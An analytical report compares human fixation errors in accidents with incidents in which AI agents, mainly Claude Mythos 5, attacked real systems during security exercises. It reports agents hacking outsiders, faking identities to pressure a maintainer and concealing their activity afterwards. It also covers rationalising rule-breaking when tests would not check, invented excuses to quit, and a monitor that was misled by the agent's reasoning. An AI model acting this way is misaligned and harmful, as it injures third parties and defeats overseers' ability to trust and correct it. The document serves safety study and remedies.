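| Its reasoning starts by stating that the situation is real | 100% |
| Its reasoning starts by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |

A low rate at one point does not prove that the model would have attacked for much longer. If each group of ten actions gave a fresh and independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of having stopped after 100 actions would be:

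1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

After 500 actions it would be about 94%. But the decisions may not be independent. A model that has explained away one sign may explain away the next for the same reason, and could then continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth. Even a model that eventually stops can do a great deal of damage first.

The researchers also replayed the period when the model was considering whether the internet was real. The model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a chance result. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous signs of the real internet, it read them correctly and never attacked those systems. But it still had a task it could not complete, and it always went on to look for other targets that might be simulated.

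Giving the model an official way to stop helped more. The researchers added an instruction allowing it to end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. In replays that started when the model found its target gone, it always ended the task within four turns. In replays that started when it was considering whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns 40% of the time. The option works best before the model has found another way to continue.

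The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit the exercise, but its command did not work. It attacked outsiders only after this first attempt failed, though nobody has shown that a working command would have prevented the attacks.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

In response to follow-up questions during the attack, Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company 89% of the time, but it also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When asked what the system was, it gave most weight to the possibility that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers. Its reasons were that it could reach the company from the exercise network and that the name matched.

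The researchers therefore compared signs that the target was real with signs that the model had no permission.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned the system or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
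| A message from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so more proof of that made almost no difference. Its mistaken belief was about permission, and evidence about permission addressed that mistake. A remedy that only helped the model recognise the real internet would have failed here.

Unprompted, the model considered ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. Yet when the researchers asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always answered that it had none. This shows that it could answer the question from the information it already had. It does not prove that the model had recognised its lack of permission before being asked, because such pointed questions can lead a model towards the expected answer.

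### A false belief, biased reasoning or indifference

In its July account, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief. The models had read that they had no internet access, so they treated what they found as part of the exercise. The company considered this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior differs from what its developers intend. If that is right, the most useful remedies are a sealed environment and an accurate prompt.

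By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now described "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness about possible harm. The main evidence is the separate copies and the falling estimates after Mythos 5 had committed itself. The research model also admitted at least some bias every time the researchers asked, though their question described the bias first.

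The two explanations overlap, because a biased process can produce a belief that the model sincerely holds. The investigators found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But the July explanation attributes the error mostly to the prompt, while the September one attributes it mostly to how the model handled the evidence that followed, which would make it a case of fixation.

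"Biased" could mean that Mythos 5 gave too much weight to its first assessment, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, or that the goal of finishing the task shaped its interpretation. The test with separate copies cannot distinguish these explanations, because a copy without the history has neither the first assessment nor the task. A further test could give the copies the original prompt and a summary of the early evidence, but no task that depended on whether the internet was real. If they recognised that it was, the task would be the more likely cause.

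The third and most worrying possibility is that a model might care so little whether its target was real that the question hardly affected what it did. In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. The added signs of reality also changed what it wrote but not what it did. But those five remarks were about practical steps, and none came while it was considering a harmful one. A plain statement that the machine was live also stopped the original plan every time, which does not fit complete indifference.

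The Mythos 5 results best fit a model that carries on unless it is certain the target is real, and finds reasons not to be certain. This combines the September reading with part of the third one, and explains why subtle cues had so little effect compared with a blunt statement. A sincere but biased belief is more plausible for the research model, because it spent so much effort on the question and left the task when it had a permitted way out. Opus 4.7 needs a different explanation, because it was wrong about permission.

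The investigators also looked inside the models for signs of hidden doubt. One tool describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Its descriptions suggested a real environment in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that the environment was simulated. Another tool found slightly stronger signs of words such as "perhaps" in those passages than in comparable ones (11.6% against 8.2%). This evidence is weak because the first tool can invent things and may have picked up only that a page looked real, as it also would in a good simulation. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive.

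A reviewer who relies on an agent's reasoning can make the same mistake as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

### What changed in newer models

Anthropic recreated the challenge in a simulation and counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better, at 31% and 33%, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had even lower rates, at 21% and 22%. The results do not support the hope, expressed in July, that models get better at this as they advance.

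Whenever the newer models acted harmfully in this test, they had already stated, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. These runs therefore don't show how often the same models would attack a real system that they mistook for a simulated one. A test that settled this would need real targets, which the developers are trying to avoid.

Training may have encouraged the mistake. Many training tasks run on imitation websites and computers, where "this is only a simulation" is true. Mythos 5 used that reasoning to justify reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025% of its practice runs. Anthropic suspects that this training makes models inclined to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. The operators at Three Mile Island had likewise learned a rule about the pressurizer that held in all their normal work.

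Some practice tasks teach the opposite lesson. A legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. The company left early versions of these tasks out of training for the final Mythos 5, partly because it thought they might make the model lazy, but it now considers that decision a mistake.

To test their effect, the researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and gave it a wider range of such tasks. The bias in its reasoning was rated from 1 to 10 in 12 simulated situations. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Although another language model gave the ratings and the situations had been chosen because they provoked biased reasoning, this is the most direct evidence that training can reduce this bias.

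### Tests in Britain with the internet left on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts at security challenges. In ten of those attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in one attempt. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 attempts, or about one in five, though most came from a single agent's sustained effort.

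In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. SC Media reports that a student in Texas warned the maintainer, and the attempt failed. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, so a false statement about being offline does not seem to explain the agents' behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted limits. But other agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

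AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test. AISI's analysis so far gave "a mixed picture". After someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This suggests that it knew it was dealing with real people, but an agent that believed the exercise was fictional might also hide what it had done from fictional characters.

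Investigators could read the model's reasoning only in summaries by a smaller model. At one point the smaller model refused to continue, stating that it would not help with plans for deceiving people and taking over accounts. The Record reports that AISI took this as support for the view that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal suggests that the reasoning contained such plans, but it does not show whether the agent thought the people it planned to deceive were real.

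At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the AISI runs as well as its own. The September report did not cover the AISI runs, whose transcripts were to be assessed separately.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four Claude incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI also planned to have METR review AISI's own incident. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's report of 5 November 2026 on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is a separate project.

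According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these investigations to establish how an agent's reasoning developed and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. Outside investigators with access to the models could repeat the replays with their own graders. They could also show results from properly sealed exercises to separate copies of Mythos 5 and measure how often the copies mistake a simulation for the real internet.

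## What the cases share and which findings carry over to AI agents

The two AI agents, like the people in the six earlier cases, kept a false assumption when evidence against it was available. The table includes only one of the four Claude models, Mythos 5, whose run worries Anthropic most.

| Case | Wrong assumption | Best evidence against it | Time available | What kept it in place | Who or what corrected it |
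|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The reactor had too much water | Coolant at its boiling point; a pipe that stayed hot | Over two hours | A rule that had always worked; a separate explanation for each sign | A newcomer probably prompted the crew to close the second valve |
| USS Vincennes | An F-14 was diving at the ship | Altitude readings that kept rising | Seven minutes | The "assumed enemy" label; reports that nobody checked | Nobody before the ship fired |
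| Kegworth | The right engine was damaged | The left engine's vibration gauge; flames seen from the cabin | 19 minutes | The shaking stopped after the pilots acted | Nobody in time |
| Air Inter 148 | The autopilot was flying a normal descent | The vertical speed display | 58 seconds | A setting that looked right; attention to direction | Nobody |
| Simulated operating theatre | The breathing tube was clear | Treatments that brought no lasting improvement | 25 minutes | Repeating one treatment, or dropping tests half done | Nine of the 39 doctors, by working through the tests |
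| Air France 447 | The aircraft had not stalled | The stall warning; a raised nose in a rapid descent | Under four and a half minutes | A warning that stopped when the pilot raised the nose | Nobody |
| Gemini CLI | The new folder existed | A list of what the parent folder contained | No known deadline | Later commands that seemed to work | The user, afterwards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was part of the exercise | Working email providers, payment pages and a public software registry | Many hours | Its own earlier conclusions; an unfinished task | Nobody before the session timed out |

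Having more time did not by itself lead to a correction. The crew at Three Mile Island had over a hundred times as long as the pilots near Strasbourg, and Mythos 5 had even longer. The crew and Mythos 5 both spent most of that time acting on their wrong assumptions rather than testing them.

In four of the cases, feedback from the system also made the mistake seem correct: the water level at Three Mile Island stayed high, the shaking at Kegworth stopped, the stall warning on Flight 447 stopped, and the Gemini agent's moves appeared to succeed.

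The operators and agents failed to use the evidence for different reasons. The Three Mile Island crew and Mythos 5 noticed it and explained it away. The pilots near Strasbourg probably never looked at it, and the Gemini agent never ran the command that would have produced it. Advice to keep an open mind could help only those who explain evidence away.

In the operating theatre case, nine doctors reached the right diagnosis themselves. This is also the only case in the table that was not selected for a bad outcome.

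### Hindsight and circular labels

The table's "best evidence" column may reflect hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, because it picks one reading out of hundreds based on what happened next. People who know an outcome rate it as more likely. Woods and Cook report that such people also overestimate what others knew beforehand and misremember what they themselves knew.

Studying accidents also leaves out cases where the same kind of mistake did no harm. In 1947, Paul Fitts and a colleague studied why military pilots misread instruments and operated the wrong controls. According to Woods and Cook, the pilots often caught these errors before anything bad happened.

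Hindsight cannot have created the errors, however. Rudolph recorded all 39 of her doctors, and the Halden researchers recorded all five of their crews, so both studies included people who succeeded with the same evidence. The replays of the Claude runs likewise include every continuation, whether or not it ends in harm. But the table cannot show how often such errors occur, or that any particular operator should have noticed the evidence.

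The Claude incidents are also a selected sample. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, examined more closely the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other cases as severe as the four. These figures do not give a failure rate, because Anthropic does not report in how many of the transcripts a model had a similar opportunity.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a different objection in 2004, that labels such as "loss of situation awareness" can be circular. If the only sign that a crew lost situation awareness is that it missed a stall, then saying it missed the stall because it lost situation awareness merely restates the failure. Woods and Cook themselves call situation awareness a label for many different mental processes. "Fixation" and Anthropic's "biased reasoning" could be circular in the same way.

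A label can explain something if researchers can measure what it refers to without knowing the outcome. "Biased reasoning" partly meets this condition, because Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with its separate copies did not depend on whether the run caused harm. The label would explain more if the size of the difference between the model and its copies also predicted which models later cause harm, but two runs are too few to tell. "Fixation" meets the condition less well, because someone who knows the answer usually has to judge whether the operator had a real chance to revise.

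The objection largely holds for "loss of situation awareness". On Flight 447, the phrase would apply both to pilots who heard the stall warning but disbelieved it and to pilots who never noticed it, though the two groups would need different help. It is more useful to ask which step of revision failed, even when nobody can say for certain, as on that flight.

### Does the comparison between people and agents hold?

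The case for applying the human research to agents has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People and agents make mistakes in similar patterns.
2. Similar patterns have similar causes.
3. Remedies that help people should therefore help agents.

There is good evidence that AI agents share at least some of human operators' failure patterns. Separate copies of two Claude models recognised signs of the real internet that the originals had explained away, much as newcomers noticed what nuclear crews had missed. Agents also build on unchecked assumptions and repeat actions that do not work.

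There is a general reason to expect findings about human operators to carry over to AI agents. Woods and Cook point out that human "and real machine" problem-solvers have limited capacities and cannot consider every possibility. Both therefore have to work from a provisional picture that may be wrong. But the central finding from the nuclear simulator studies, that crews catch their execution errors and miss their diagnosis errors, still needs an equivalent test on agents.

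The second premise is much weaker and can fail even among people. In Morrison's model, a doctor may keep a wrong diagnosis either because they discount the evidence or because they can't think of an alternative, and an observer could hardly tell which.

People and agents both perform worse over a long task, but for different reasons. People get tired, and rest restores them. Agents have no body to rest, so a shorter or cleaner context is more likely to help. Startle is a bodily reflex and has no evident counterpart in agents.

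AI agents are subject to influences that have no exact counterpart in people, such as training that rewards a model for passing a test. Anthropic used a classifier to look for practice runs in which a model recognised a rule, argued that it could be bypassed and then broke it. The classifier flagged about 2% to 3% of recent models' runs. In Mythos 5's flagged runs, the most common argument, at 42%, was that the tests would not check for compliance.

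Organisations influence people in a comparable way. Woods and Cook note that the US Navy implicitly showed other captains what it wanted by treating the commander of the Stark differently from the commander of the Vincennes. But those captains already had habits and values from elsewhere, whereas training forms a model's habits.

An agent's own earlier text also influences it. People, too, feel bound by what they have said and done, but their memory is partial, and nobody can erase it. Researchers can delete an agent's earlier conclusions, which makes some remedies easier. For example, a developer can start another copy of the model with the same training and no memory of the past hour, which a hospital cannot do with an anaesthetist.

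The conclusion therefore does not follow from the premises, but some remedies may still carry over. Listing a folder's contents or keeping the cooling water flowing helps regardless of what caused the false belief. Remedies aimed at a mental or bodily state are less likely to transfer. For example, the COOL checklist for pilots begins with deliberate relaxation, which does not apply to an agent.

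Few researchers have applied human-factors methods to agents' own mistakes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) comes closest. It sorts "cognitive errors" into four categories by the function the agent failed to perform adequately. One category covers failures in carrying out an action, such as writing code that does not handle errors properly. The paper stresses that these errors are observable flaws and do not imply a human-like mind.

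They also think the method is especially useful when an agent records its reasoning. The Claude incidents are a reason for caution about such records, since Anthropic at first relied too heavily on what its models had written. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed among themselves about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) also draws on research into mode errors, but it classifies failures between people and agents rather than an agent's mistakes about its surroundings.

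### What time pressure means for an agent

Time pressure on an agent can mean a limit on its steps or tokens, a message that time is short, or an environment that changes while it reasons. Most agents do not face a changing environment. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that in coding and most computer use, nothing changes until the agent acts.

When an agent has a limited number of steps, checking its beliefs uses steps it could spend on the task, and it may get little warning that it needs to check. Song and Cai measured when the share of correct beliefs and the success rate of actions each fell below 60%. Beliefs fell below that level first in 49% of 2,813 simulated runs, and actions did in 12%. Beliefs reached that point about two steps earlier on average, but the median gap was zero, so in many runs there was no time to discover the problem before actions fell below 60%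 too.

Telling a model that time is short may not make it work faster. *Engagement Process* (2026) tested versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with different token budgets. The smallest budget came with an instruction that time was urgent and the answer was needed immediately. Versions trained only for correctness solved about 77% to 81% of the problems across the budgets, but they were free to write far more than the budget, so this accuracy does not show that they adapted to it.

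Pressure can also change which actions an agent chooses. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful one for the same job. The safe tool kept returning errors, and messages put the agent under one of six kinds of pressure, including lack of time. All six made agents more likely to choose the harmful tool, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79% of cases under pressure.

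*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) attributes such choices to the agent putting the task ahead of the rules rather than to a lack of ability. This differs from a wrong assessment, because the agents in PropensityBench had accurate descriptions of what both tools did.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of time pressure. Agents played three simple games, including one in which they guided a snake to food, and the games kept moving while the agents reasoned. The researchers measured time in tokens so that the computer's speed would not matter. The game moved on after every 32,000 tokens at the lowest pressure and after every 4,000 at the highest. If an agent had not chosen an action by then, the game used a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

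An agent that reasons for 20,000 tokens at the highest pressure therefore acts on a picture that is five moves old:

20,000 / 4,000 = 5

The researchers compared an agent that planned at length, one that had to answer within each move, and one that combined both approaches by running two models in parallel. One model planned while the other chose each move, using the latest view of the game and whatever the planner had written so far. Scores run from 0 to 1.

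| Agent | Lowest time pressure | Highest time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plans at length | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Combines planning with quick answers | 0.90 | 0.58 |

In one game, the planning agent steered the snake into a wall because its plan did not account for the snake having moved. The new evidence never reached the agent while it was reasoning, so the error was not fixation. The quick agent kept up with the game at every level of time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Cutting a reasoning model off at the deadline did not help either, because it usually took no action.

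The combination resembles a control room in which one person thinks while others operate the plant. Its success supports that arrangement, though running two models at once may account for some of the benefit. Wen and colleagues mainly used DeepSeek models from 2025, and newer models may reason in fewer tokens.

*Late but Valuable* (2026) shows the same conflict with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Answers without reasoning met the deadline 97% of the time and had an average gain of 0.05 on the paper's scale. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning had an average gain of 0.53, but none met the deadline. The model may have reasoned longer when more was at stake, so the extra reasoning may not explain the whole difference in gain.

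None of these experiments varies the time available and counts how often an agent abandons a false assumption. Researchers could do this with replays by restarting a run from a point where the agent holds a false assumption, changing how many steps it has left, and recording whether it checks that assumption.

### Five remedies, on people and on agents

| Remedy | Evidence from people | Evidence from agents |
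|---|---|---|
| Fresh eyes | Simulator studies and incident reports, but no controlled comparison | Separate copies judged evidence better, but not during a live run |
| Probing | Observed in simulators, but not tested as a remedy | Tested in small simulated worlds |
| Naming alternatives | Training helped officers find conflicting evidence, with little proof of better decisions | One promising system that keeps several hypotheses |
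| Stopping rules | Used in nuclear plants, but not in a controlled trial | Tested on benchmarks and recorded runs |
| Permission to stop | Not tested in any of the human studies described here | Tested in replays of one run |

The value of **fresh eyes** may depend on what the newcomer reads. Anthropic gave other Claude models the full history of the Mythos 5 run, up to the point where it committed to its plan. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always declined to take the next step, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. But when Opus 5 received the history of the internal research model's run, it almost always went ahead. A different model is not a reliable safeguard if it is given the original's reasoning, and a human newcomer who hears the old diagnosis faces a similar risk.

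Newcomers often also know that something has gone wrong, which may be part of why they help. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of being new. An agent takes over another agent's failed run, either with no warning or with a notice that the earlier steps contain serious errors. If most of the benefit came from the notice, a standing instruction to look for errors might provide some of the same benefit without a newcomer.

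**Probing** works only if the agent checks the right belief and accepts the result. Song and Cai derive a limit for agents that check only the beliefs they doubt:

share of errors caught ≤ 1 − confident errors / all errors

If an agent checks only the beliefs it doubts, and it is confident of eight of its ten false beliefs, it can catch at most two. Checking also failed when the research model misread its results and when two Halden crews never asked for the results of their checks. Writing down before a check what each result would mean could help in both settings, but neither study tested this.

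An agent can name an alternative and still not act on it. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would take its next step if it were certain that the target was real. It wrote that it would not in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. When the researchers pointed out that its reasoning looked one-sided, it fully agreed 60% of the time but changed its conclusion only 28% of the time.

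Woods and Cook suggest having someone else do the criticizing, such as a devil's advocate on the team. For an AI agent, the critic could be a separate copy that reads only the evidence.

**Stopping rules** depend on recognising the right signs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an automatic mode in which a classifier can block actions. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user what to do, which resembles Strobhar's two-strike rule. Anthropic applied the classifier to the recorded runs and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. The nuclear procedures have similar gaps.

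In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Asking a person after repeated blocks is therefore an important part of the rule.

**Permission to stop** matters when an operator has a reason to continue despite the danger. Woods and Cook describe an airline captain who landed in freezing rain at Dryden, Ontario, to refuel. He could not turn off the engines, because the airport had no equipment to restart them, and safety rules forbade removing ice from the wings while an engine was running. Refusing to take off would have stranded the passengers, cost the airline money and exposed him to possible sanctions. He tried to take off, and the aircraft crashed because its wings were iced. A clear right to cancel the flight might have helped him more than any advice about his mental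 model.

Having an approved way to end the task helped the research model, but agents may use such an option too often. In 19% of Mythos 5's flagged practice runs, it invented an excuse to give up. Anthropic does not report how often a model with this option would abandon a task it could have finished.
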